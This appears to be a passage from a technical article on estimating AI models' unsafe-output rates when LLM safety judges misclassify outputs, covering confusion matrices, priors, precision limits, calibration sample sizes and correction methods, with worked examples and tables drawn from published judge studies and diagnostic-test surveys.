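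The example matrix satisfies all four, but a real judge's matrix may not. In Broadwater and Broadwater's comparison, the judge gave the middle label more often than the bottom one to responses that the human grader put in the bottom grade. When a classifier confuses two categories this badly, Swartz and colleagues suggest swapping the two labels before the analysis, if the constraint then holds.

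The constraints still allow a continuous range of true proportions and error rates that explain the same data. Suppose that Model A's outputs were 0% unsafe, 10% intermediate and 90% safe, and that the judge labelled 1.8% of safe outputs unsafe instead of 1%. With a small change to one other error rate, the expected label proportions are again exactly (0.0215, 0.114, 0.8645). Collecting more labels from this judge would not let us distinguish this case from one with a true unsafe rate of 1%.

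### Why flat priors on the error rates are a mistake

Only the prior can favour one of these explanations over another, and a flat prior doesn't. Swartz and colleagues call using a flat prior here nonsensical model building, and "strongly recommend against" setting the Dirichlet parameters for the error rates to 1. They prefer to try several informative priors and compare the results.

An illustrative two-grade calculation uses flat priors over all unsafe rates, sensitivities from 0.5 to 1, and false-positive rates from 0 to 0.5. If 2.15% of an unlimited number of outputs are labelled unsafe, the posterior for the true unsafe rate is almost flat from 0 to 2.15%, then declines to zero at 4.3%. The 95% upper bound is about 3.3%, and labelling more outputs with the same judge will not lower it. This bound is still informative, but the 4.3% limit comes entirely from assuming that the judge catches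 at least half of the unsafe outputs.

Swartz and colleagues tested their model on 1,000 artificial observations in six categories, with a classifier that was right only half the time. The true share of the first category was 0.20. Flat priors gave an estimate of 0.15 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.10. When the priors for the error rates were centred on the true values and had the weight of 40 observations per category, the estimate was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.07. By the figures in their table, the true share lies half a posterior standard deviation from the flat-prior estimate, although they write that it lies more than five away. The flat priors' main fault here is that they give an imprecise estimate. With correct labels, the standard deviation would have been about 0.013.

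Lindley was less concerned, remarking in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Wang, Wang and Swartz, in *Inference for Misclassified Multinomial Data with Covariates*, suggest he may have meant that the analyst can still calculate the posterior once the prior and the likelihood are written down. That is true, as the calculation above shows. They reply that the posterior can still give weight to absurd values, and Swartz and colleagues add that the sampling method may take very long to converge. For a safety evaluation, the bigger problem is that readers expect more data to reduce the influence of the prior. Here some of that influence remains however much data is collected, so an evaluator who reports such an interval should publish the prior for M beside it.

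The better solution is to measure the errors. Wang and colleagues add outputs that have both an ordinary label and a correct one, as in a calibration set. Suppose trusted humans find 50 unsafe outputs in the set, of which the judge labelled 40 unsafe, 7 intermediate and 3 safe. Adding these counts to a Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) prior for the first row of M gives a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (41, 8, 4). The model is identifiable once every row has such data.

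### How often safety judges are wrong

Published error rates vary widely. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 outputs, half of which a majority of three people had judged harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a dedicated classifier and three general language models on 596 outputs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checks GPT-4o-mini on 200 responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people check Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 1,050 responses. The industry consortium MLCommons reports the errors of a group of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

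The table gives the rates from these sources, some calculated from other published figures. The last column applies each pair of rates to a model whose true unsafe rate is 1%.

| Source | Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Apparent unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | 98% | 12% | 13% |
| Eiras and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 17% |
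| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues, first person | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Mishra and colleagues, second person | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Group of judges | 84% | 38% | 38% |

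Qwen2.5-7B, the judge with the most accurate apparent rate, misses five out of six unsafe outputs. Its few false alarms happen to offset these misses in the total. By comparison, the running example uses an optimistic false-alarm rate for safe outputs.

These figures probably overstate the problem for routine evaluations. Test sets for judges tend to contain difficult cases, whereas most outputs from a well-behaved model are plain refusals that any judge can recognise. MLCommons tuned its judges to miss as little as possible and used them on responses to jailbreak attempts, which people also find hard to grade. It warns against treating its unsafe rates as precise and compares each system with a fixed reference. This comparison removes some of the error the systems share, but not errors that differ between systems.

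Small calibration samples also leave the labeler's error rates uncertain. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 1 of 88 safe responses, which under a flat prior gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 6.1% for its false-positive rate. Across that interval, a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would have an apparent rate of about 1.2% to 7%.

Newer judges are better in some respects. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a test on 200 human-labelled responses. Among the responses a first judge was uncertain about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful ones and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini. But the first judge also confidently rated ten harmful responses as harmless, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the same one of these. Either the judges miss the same kinds of harm or some of the human labels are debatable, and ten cases are too few to tell which.

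### Error rates that depend on the sample

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still be useless. One that labels everything safe would be right about 99% of Model A's outputs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with responses translated into five languages. On advice in areas such as finance, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was only 0.09, because the judge gave nearly every response the same verdict. Most of the judges were much more consistent on violent and criminal content.

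Another common mistake is to confuse sensitivity with the share of labels that are right. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people disagreed with 11.3% of a judge's "unsafe" labels and 1.7% of its "safe" labels. The sample contained equal numbers of each label, so the sensitivity looks like 98%. If the judge had marked only 5% of the original outputs unsafe, the same disagreement rates would imply a sensitivity of 74%.

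Selection also explains why *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, found that judges did only slightly better than chance. All of the outputs came from attacks on models, and another judge had already flagged every one as harmful. People considered 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs). The study shows that judges perform poorly on outputs that another judge has already flagged. It doesn't give a false-positive rate for ordinary outputs, because the sample left out the easy cases.

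Error rates measured on one sample may not hold for another, as the figures from Mishra and colleagues show. Their judge flagged 15.5% of the checked responses but only 3.7% of the full collection of 41,944, a gap far too large to be chance. Correcting the 3.7% with the first person's error rates gives a true rate of 1.0%, while the second person's rates give −4.3%. A judge that flags 7.3% of harmless outputs could not have flagged only 3.7% of all outputs, so that error rate cannot hold for the full collection.

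A judge's error rates also depend on wording. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the same outputs as stories, the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 12% to 36%, although a person gave the rewritten outputs the same labels as the originals. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on 35,508 Chinese responses to reworded requests. None of the judges caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses to one kind of rewording, which was also one of the two kinds that produced the most unsafe responses. The judge's instructions affect its errors too. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues found that combining several prompts gave higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than using a single one. A confusion matrix therefore describes how a judge with particular instructions labels a particular kind of output.

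### What a true label means when people disagree

All of this assumes that each output has a true grade and that trusted humans can find it. People often disagree about harm. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Agreement is lower on borderline material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, though most disagreements were one step apart on a four-point scale. Agreement can also be high, as in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), where a judge and a person reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether each of 185 responses gave usable harmful content.

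Raters disagree more about some models' outputs than others'. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), seventeen raters had an alpha of 0.80 overall but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. They most often disagreed about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless reply. Under a rubric that gives refusals the top grade and evasive answers the middle one, that disagreement affects the net score but not the unsafe rate.

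Some of the disagreement reflects different values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Ratings varied most for prompts of moderate to high harm. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. On their own, these personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. But a panel drawn from one group would still shift the results in one direction.

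In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three causes of disagreement between raters: lapses of attention, real differences in interpretation, and the usual requirement to pick one answer even when two seem reasonable. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their experiment on toxic comments, standard validation selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

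A stricter rubric can reduce disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three language models given the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three people. The people made some of their errors by putting a conversation in a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition. But consistent labels can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong by human standards.

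θ1 is therefore best defined as the proportion of outputs that a stated procedure would grade unsafe, such as a majority of three trained people using a published rubric. A different procedure would estimate a different quantity. For example, two people checked the same 1,050 responses for Mishra and colleagues, and one flagged 161 (15.3%) while the other flagged 103 (9.8%). Checking more outputs would not remove this difference, so an evaluator should report both percentages or explain why they chose one.

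Even with an agreed definition, careless human labeling distorts the measured error rates. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, and the human graders catch 95% of them but mistakenly flag 2% of the safe ones. They flag 2.93% of outputs in total. A perfect judge would flag only 32% of those outputs, and the evaluator would conclude that the judge's sensitivity was 32%.

When several people grade each output, a model can treat the true grade as unknown and estimate each grader's errors. Swartz and colleagues did this with five doctors' ratings of 45 patients' fitness for anaesthesia, made on a four-point scale. The true category was clear for most patients, but one patient's seven ratings split three to four between the top two categories. The probability that this patient belonged in the first category ranged from 0.11 to 0.57, depending on the prior and the constraint.

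## How many outputs and how many human labels are needed when the judge errs?

An evaluator who uses a judge has to choose how many outputs the judge grades, and how many of those outputs people also grade to measure the judge's errors. Medical statisticians faced the same choice in surveys that rely on imperfect diagnostic tests. They found that uncertainty about a test's error rates can make a precise estimate impossible, however many people take the test. An evaluator can run into the same problem by collecting thousands of judge grades, which cost little, and only a few human labels.

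### Two infections and their imperfect tests

Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (1999), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, planned a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among pregnant women in Quebec. They wanted a 95% interval of length 0.10 for the share infected, under the average-coverage criterion. In an earlier study, the blood test was positive for 65 of 68 infected women and negative for all 22 uninfected women. If the test's sensitivity were exactly 65/68 and its specificity exactly 100%, 309 women would be enough.

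But results from 90 women do not determine error rates exactly. When Rahme and colleagues turned these results into beta priors by adding a tenth of an observation to each count, the required sample rose to about 580 women. When they added a whole observation instead, as a flat prior does, even 2,000 women were not enough. Both priors are reasonable, and they differ mainly in how they treat the 22 negative results. The first gives an 89% probability that the specificity is above 99%, and the second gives 21% (both calculated from the priors).

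They estimated the sample size needed under the second prior by fitting a curve to the simulated coverage and extrapolating it, which gave 56,506 women. That estimate is probably optimistic. The simulated coverage was flat at 0.920, 0.920 and 0.921 for samples of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, while the curve rose from 0.920 to 0.930, so coverage may not reach the target of 0.950 at any sample size. Trying the test on another 90 women would have helped far more than enlarging the survey. That would have doubled the validation data, and with the same proportions of correct results, the survey would need 385 women under the first prior and 605 under the second.

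Rahme and colleagues also considered a rare condition that affects at most 10% of the population. If the test's sensitivity and specificity are both exactly 0.9, intervals of length 0.04 have an average coverage of 0.950 when 1,473 people are tested. If the planners know only that both rates lie between 0.9 and 1, average coverage drops to 0.618, even though the test is at least as accurate as before. An interval of that length would have a coverage of 0.40 with no data, because the prior is uniform from 0 to 0.1. They point out that a test that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one if the analyst knows it is always wrong.

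*Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies* (Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues, 2004) applies the ALC to this problem. Its example is infection with Strongyloides, a parasitic worm, among Cambodian refugees. Earlier data put the prevalence at about 76%, the sensitivity of a blood test at 80% to 95%, and the test's specificity at 36% to 95%. The standard formula for a perfect test gives a sample size of 70 for a 95% interval of length 0.20. With the blood test, the average length never falls below 0.259, even with an unlimited sample.

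Adding a second test, a microscope examination of stool samples, lowers this limit to 0.198. The target of 0.20 is then just achievable, but it requires 32,809 people because the required sample grows very quickly as the target approaches the limit. Using a 90% interval instead of a 95% one lowers the limit to 0.167 and the required sample to 378 people.

The benefit of a second test depends on the two tests erring independently, given the person's true condition. Dendukuri and colleagues consider this reasonable for tests that work in different ways, and warn that the sample may otherwise need to be even larger. Two language models judging the same output by the same rubric are much more alike than a blood test and a microscope. In the comparison described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 overlooked the same nine of ten harmful responses. A second judge is therefore a doubtful substitute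 for human labels.

### The precision limit

As the previous section showed, the corrected unsafe rate depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate when unsafe outputs are rare. Having the judge grade more outputs does not reveal its false-positive rate, so the interval for the unsafe rate has to allow for every plausible value of the false-positive rate. The precision limit is the interval length that remains however many outputs the judge grades.

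Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less than uncertainty about the false-positive rate, because sensitivity applies only to the few unsafe outputs, while the false-positive rate applies to all the others. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, likewise warn that estimates for rare diseases can depend heavily on uncertainty about the test's error rates.

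*Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026) uses data from Shanghai to plan a depression survey. The study that validated the questionnaire included 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. At a prevalence of 2.7%, a validation study of this size limits the survey's precision to ±2.9 percentage points, which misses the target of ±2.0. Specificity accounts for 97% of the uncertainty from the validation study, even though the study had 36 times as many people without depression as with it.

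A more specific test also reduces the sample size. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* considers surveys used to decide whether the prevalence of a tropical disease is above 2%. With five clusters of people and a test that has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, each cluster needs about 1,300 people. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts this to 400.

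### A formula for three grades

Dendukuri and colleagues study only tests with two outcomes. Lee and colleagues extend the correction for judge errors to more than two grades but derive its variance only for two. The three-grade variance below is a new calculation using the same large-sample approximation.

Let w = (−1, 0, 1) be the values of the three true grades, and let u = M⁻¹w be the corrected values of the judge's labels. For the example judge, u is (−1.308, −0.049, 1.068), as in the previous section. The corrected net score is the average of u over the n outputs the judge labels.

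If the evaluator knew M exactly, the variance of this average would be Var_q(u)/n, where Var_q(u) is the variance of u for one randomly chosen label. In practice the evaluator estimates M from human labels. A small error δM in the matrix changes its inverse by −M⁻¹·δM·M⁻¹, which changes the estimated net score by −θᵀ·δM·u. Row j of δM, multiplied by u, is the error in the average value of u among the mj calibration outputs whose true grade is j. Its variance is Var_Mj(u)/mj, where Var_Mj(u) is the variance of u when row j of M gives the label probabilities. Adding the independent errors gives

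Var(Δ) ≈ Var_q(u)/n + Σ θj²·Var_Mj(u)/mj.

Only the first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs. The 95% interval therefore can't be narrower than 2 × 1.96 times the square root of the second term.

With two grades and w = (1, 0), the two values in u differ by 1/(Se + Sp − 1). A quantity that takes one of two values has a variance equal to the squared difference between them times the probability of each, so the formula becomes

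[p(1 − p)/n + θ1²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − θ1)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where m1 and m0 are the numbers of human labels for unsafe and other outputs. This is the variance that Lee and colleagues give.

For Model A, whose outputs are 1% unsafe, 9% intermediate and 90% safe, Var_q(u) is 0.232, while the variance of a single output with perfect labels would be 0.118. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, an interval of length 0.10 would require about 356 outputs, compared with 181 with perfect labels.

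The error rates also have to be measured. The variances of u within the three rows of M are 0.425, 0.202 and 0.102. With 100 human labels for each true grade, the second term of the formula is

(0.01² × 0.425 + 0.09² × 0.202 + 0.90² × 0.102)/100 ≈ 0.00084,

which gives a precision limit of 0.114. No number of judge grades would bring the interval down to 0.10.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the safe outputs, which make up 90% of the total but received only a third of the labels. The best split makes each mj proportional to θj times the square root of Var_Mj(u). For 300 labels, that means about 6 unsafe, 36 intermediate and 258 safe outputs, and the precision limit falls to 0.076. A random sample of 300 outputs would contain about 3 unsafe, 27 intermediate and 270 safe ones, and has the same limit to three decimal places. Such a sample has a 5% chance of containing no unsafe outputs,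 and the first row of M would then come entirely from the prior. This matters little for the net score because so few of Model A's outputs are unsafe.

The table shows how many outputs the judge must grade for Model A, by the normal approximation.

| Target length | Error rates known exactly | 300 labels, random sample | 300 labels, 100 per grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 89 | 104 | 132 |
| 0.15 | 158 | 214 | 372 |
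| 0.12 | 247 | 416 | 2,400 |
| 0.10 | 356 | 856 | impossible |
| 0.08 | 557 | 6,300 | impossible |

### When the human labels are enough on their own

If the evaluator used only human labels for 300 randomly chosen outputs from Model A, the interval for the net score would be 0.078 long. Using those labels to calibrate a judge that then grades an unlimited number of outputs would shorten the interval only to 0.076.

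The gain is so small because the judge's errors add almost as much variance as unlimited judging removes. The variance of a corrected label is 0.232, of which 0.118 comes from real differences between outputs and 0.114 from the judge's errors. With a random calibration sample of size m, human grading alone would leave a variance of 0.118/m. Unlimited judging removes that variance but adds 0.114/m because the judge's error rates are uncertain. A judge used in this way helps only if its errors contribute less variance than the real differences between outputs.

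The table compares the two approaches for Model A and for Model B, whose outputs are 5% unsafe, 1% intermediate and 94% safe. All intervals use 300 randomly chosen human labels and the normal approximation, and the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs.

| | Net score, people only | Net score, calibrated judge | Unsafe rate, people only | Unsafe rate, calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
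| Model A | 0.078 | 0.076 | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Model B | 0.101 | 0.078 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |

The judge is useful for Model B, but it makes the estimate of Model A's unsafe rate less precise for a given number of human labels. Even with unlimited judge grades, that estimate needs about 760 human labels to match the precision of 300 used directly. This comparison slightly understates the judge's value, because an evaluator with a random calibration sample can combine the direct evidence from the human labels with the judge's grades, as better estimators do.

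For a rare category, the two-grade formula implies that the judge has the advantage only if its false-positive rate is below approximately θ1·Se·(2Se − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.80 and an unsafe rate of 1%, this limit is about 0.5%, and the example judge's false-positive rate of 1.4% is above it. GPT-4o-mini, with the error rates reported earlier, would have the advantage only for models with an unsafe rate above about 1.7%.

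Lee and colleagues derive the exact condition for two grades. Under it, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity never has the advantage if both are below 85%. At 90%, the judge has the advantage only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At 99%, the lower end of that range is about 1%. They checked seven judges against the condition using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of model responses, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

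Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the same idea on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 6 of the 56 pairings would reduce the number of human labels needed. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, none would. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, and about 31% fewer labels were needed than with direct human checking.

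A judge's high agreement with the truth does not reliably predict these savings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that retrieve documents before answering, similarly concludes that a poorly calibrated judge may add many labels without meaningfully reducing uncertainty.

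These comparisons assume that one calibration set serves one model. A judge becomes much more attractive when the same calibration set serves several models.

### The unsafe rate and the limits of the normal approximation

The three-grade formula also works for the unsafe rate, with w = (1, 0, 0). The corrected values of the labels are then 1.264, −0.073 and −0.010. With 100 human labels per grade and an unlimited number of judged outputs, the interval for Model A is 1% ± 2.3 percentage points. The best split of the same 300 labels, about 11 unsafe, 54 intermediate and 235 safe, narrows this to ±1.7 points. Having people grade 300 random outputs instead would give ±1.1 points.

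All three intervals extend below zero, a sign that the normal approximation has failed. It fails because the calibration set contains too few false alarms. The judge labels 1% of safe outputs unsafe, so we expect one false alarm among 100 safe calibration outputs. The table shows how the corrected unsafe rate depends on the actual number of false alarms, assuming the rest of M is correct and the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs.

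| False alarms among 100 safe outputs | Probability | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.2% |
| 3 | 6% | −1.3% |

The corrected rate is negative about a quarter of the time. When the judge labels no safe outputs as unsafe in the calibration data, its estimated false-alarm rate is zero, so the corrected rate is too high and its estimated variance is too small.

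Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration group before computing the interval, then cutting the interval off at 0 and 1. A Bayesian analysis handles it more naturally by giving each row of M a Dirichlet posterior and ruling out combinations with negative rates, so the interval stays within the possible range and is usually lopsided. The normal formula still gives a useful first estimate of the sample sizes, but an evaluator who expects only a few false alarms in the calibration set should check the plan by simulation.

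The judge's labels can still give an upper bound on the unsafe rate. False alarms can only add to the share of outputs labelled unsafe, so the true rate is at most q1/M11 whatever the specificity, and the evaluator has to estimate only the sensitivity. For Model A this bound is 0.0215/0.80, or 2.7%. If the judge caught 9 of 11 unsafe calibration outputs, a flat prior gives a 95% probability that its sensitivity is above 0.56, and using 0.56 in place of 0.80 raises the bound to 3.8%. A developer could therefore need very few human labels to show that a model's unsafe rate is below 5%, provided those labels include enough unsafe outputs.

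### Finding unsafe outputs to label

Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive rule for dividing calibration labels between two grades. The evaluator first collects a pilot sample, for example 10 outputs of each true grade, and estimates the judge's two error rates after adding one correct and one incorrect label to each group. In the notation used here, the rest of the labels should bring the totals to the ratio

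m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)],

where p is the share of outputs that the judge labels unsafe. In their simulations with 200 calibration labels, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

The rule assumes that both error rates are small, and it uses the apparent unsafe rate in place of the true one. For Model A, with the true error rates, it would assign 23 of 300 labels to unsafe outputs, while the exact optimum is 10. This makes the interval only about 1% longer, but the evaluator has to find more than twice as many unsafe outputs. With a pilot of 10 outputs per grade, the most likely result is no false positives and two misses. The estimated error rates are then 1/12 and 3/12, and the rule assigns 11 labels to unsafe outputs. This is close to the optimum only because the overestimated false-positive rate offsets the rule's own error.

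The larger difficulty is finding enough unsafe outputs for the pilot. When 1% of outputs are unsafe, people have to read about 1,000 random outputs to find 10 unsafe ones. Choi and colleagues note that such a search may be necessary, but their comparison doesn't account for it. Those 1,000 human labels would be enough to estimate the unsafe rate directly to within about 0.6 percentage points.

Searching for unsafe outputs only among those the judge flagged is faster, but it can't measure the judge's sensitivity. The example judge would flag 215 of 10,000 outputs from Model A, and 80 of those would be unsafe. Since the judge flagged all 80, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, no matter how many unsafe outputs it missed.

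A better approach is to have people label some outputs from every group, at different rates. The judge would label 1,140 of the 10,000 outputs intermediate, including 15 unsafe ones, and 8,645 safe, including 5 unsafe ones. If people read every output that the judge labelled unsafe or intermediate, they would find 95 of the 100 unsafe outputs after 1,355 labels. They would also read a random sample of the outputs labelled safe, giving each one more weight to make up for those they skipped. The estimate from this sample is unavoidably noisy, because a sample of 500 has only about a 25% chance of containing an unsafe output, and each one found would count as about 17.

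*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends a similar design, in which the judge rates every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the judge's ratings are less predictive.

Evaluators can also produce unsafe outputs deliberately, using jailbreaks or a model without safety training. This takes little effort, but the judge may miss these outputs more or less often than it misses the rare unsafe outputs of a mostly safe model.

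### Choosing both samples under one budget

Suppose a judge grade costs c and a human label costs h, and people label a random sample of m outputs. Write A for the sum of θj·Var_Mj(u) and D for Var_q(u). The variance is then A/m + D/n, and the cost is h·m + c·n. For a given variance, the cheapest design has

m/n = √(A·c / (D·h)),

and to reach a variance of τ² it costs (√(hA) + √(cD))²/τ². Choi and colleagues derive the same expression for two grades with the best split of calibration labels.

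Suppose a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge grade. An interval of length 0.10 for Model A's net score then takes 200 human labels and about 2,850 judge grades, which together cost as much as 229 human labels. Without the judge, 181 human labels would give the same length. For Model B, the best design costs as much as 247 human labels, compared with 304 for human labels alone.

The judge's advantage grows when several models share a calibration set. For ten models with the same mix of outputs as Model A, the cheapest design uses 254 human labels in total and about 1,150 judge grades per model. It costs as much as 369 human labels, while grading without the judge would take 1,812 human labels. The saving depends on the judge having the same error rates for all ten models. Any mistake in the calibration also shifts all ten scores in the same direction, so it affects the scores themselves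 more than comparisons between models.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for checking a design. The share of the variance that comes from calibration should equal the share of the budget spent on human labels. In an experiment with 1,000 prompts and 50 human labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from calibration, so the researchers should have bought more labels. For Model A, the three-grade formula attributes 91% to calibration at the same sample sizes.

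The best balance between outputs and human labels depends on their relative costs. Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen*, asked how to divide 1,000 tests between a field survey and laboratory validation when every test costs the same. With an expected prevalence of 15%, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 98%, about a third of the tests should go to validation, with at least twice as many measuring specificity as sensitivity.

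All of these calculations require a guess at the true proportions and the judge's error rates. The ALC avoids relying on a single guess by averaging over priors, and it can cover both sample sizes at once. The following procedure is a proposal that combines the simulation method of Dendukuri and colleagues with the search over allocations of Larremore and colleagues:

1. Set the limit ℓmax, a budget, and the costs c and h. Choose priors for the true proportions and for each row of M, using a pilot or an earlier calibration set.
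2. Pick a number of human labels m, and spend the rest of the budget on judge grades, which determines n.
3. Draw one set of true proportions and one confusion matrix from the priors. Simulate human grades and judge labels for m random outputs, and judge labels alone for n others.
4. Compute the posterior for Δ from both sets of outputs together, for example with the Gibbs sampler described earlier, holding the human grades fixed. Record the length of the HPD interval.
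5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times and average the lengths.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a range of values of m, including the largest the budget allows, where people do all the grading. Fit a smooth curve to the averages and choose the m with the shortest one.
7. If that average is above ℓmax, raise the budget and start again from step 2. If it is well below, try a smaller budget.

Step 4 uses each human grade as direct evidence about the model and as evidence about the judge. The judge's labels also limit how high its false-positive rate can be.

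The simulation is slow because every simulated data set needs its own run of the Gibbs sampler. Dendukuri and colleagues saved time by replacing each posterior with a beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. For the net score, the beta distribution would have to be rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They also found that simulating several data sets from the same parameter values adds little precision, so it is better to draw new parameter values for each data set.

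For two grades, the program described in McGill University's *Bayesian sample size determination for prevalence and diagnostic studies* (2019) finds the ALC sample size for one or two imperfect tests and can allow for tests that make the same mistakes. It can also calculate the precision limit, which an evaluator should do first, because if the limit is above the target, only better information about the judge will help. The program does not choose the size of the calibration set, but the evaluator can enter the priors that calibration sets of different sizes would produce and compare the results.

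Liu shows that a joint design can make a survey much more likely to reach its target precision on the same budget. The depression survey had about 45,600 units to spend, with each invitation costing one unit and each validation participant costing five. Keeping the original validation study and spending the rest on invitations allowed 40,334 invitations, but this design reached the target in only 3 of 10,000 simulations. A joint design used 21,708 invitations and validated 240 people with depression and 4,538 without. It reached the target in 53% of simulations. This rate is close to half because the design meets the target on average, like the ALC. Doubling the budget raised the rate to 100%.

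## Which ways of correcting for judge error work best?

Most of the sample sizes in the previous section assume that judge error is corrected by inverting the judge's confusion matrix. Other corrections give more precise estimates from the same labels. For Model A's net score, the best of them needs about half as many human labels to reach the same precision. But these corrections require the human-graded outputs to be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, which inverting the matrix doesn't. The choice of method therefore depends mostly on where the human-graded outputs came from.

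### Two ways to read a calibration set

Each calibration output has a human grade and a judge label, so an evaluator can estimate the probability of either one given the other. The confusion matrix contains the probability of each label given the grade. For instance, the example judge labels 80% of unsafe outputs unsafe. An evaluator can also estimate the probability of each grade given the label, and 37% of the Model A outputs labelled unsafe really are unsafe.

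Each direction gives a correction that replaces the raw label values of −1, 0 and 1. The table shows both corrections for Model A, calculated from the example matrix.

| Judge's label | Raw value | Value from inverting the matrix | Average true value given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | −1 | −1.308 | 0.047 |
| Intermediate | 0 | −0.049 | 0.303 |
| Safe | 1 | 1.068 | 0.988 |

Averaged over Model A's labels, both sets of corrected values give the true net score of 0.89. The values in the last column are closer together, which makes the estimate less noisy, but they depend on how common each grade is. For example, the average true value of an output labelled unsafe is −0.61 for Model B, which has five times as many unsafe outputs. The values from the inverted matrix are the same for both models.

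### The plug-in correction

Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set and put them straight into the Rogan-Gladen formula. Their interval uses the variance and the extra calibration labels described earlier. They also add about four imaginary outputs to the judged set, half of them labelled positive, and shift the interval's centre slightly to allow for the formula's curvature.

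In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels, these 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, whatever the true accuracy. They were also long. When half the answers are correct, the variance formula gives a length of about 0.21, compared with the 0.14 that 200 human labels would give if used directly.

The method also worked well on real data from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged comparisons involving six models, and human votes served as the truth. Over 100 random splits, with 10% of the comparisons used for calibration, coverage was between 95% and 99% and average interval lengths were between 0.18 and 0.27.

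Removing bias does not always improve a ranking, because the correction adds noise. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw labels never put all six models in the right order, and the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw labels gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in 46%. Using 40% of the data for calibration reversed this: the raw labels gave the right order in 61% of splits and the corrected scores in 75%. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is safer may do better with raw labels from a good judge than with a correction based on few human labels.

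### Adding back the average error

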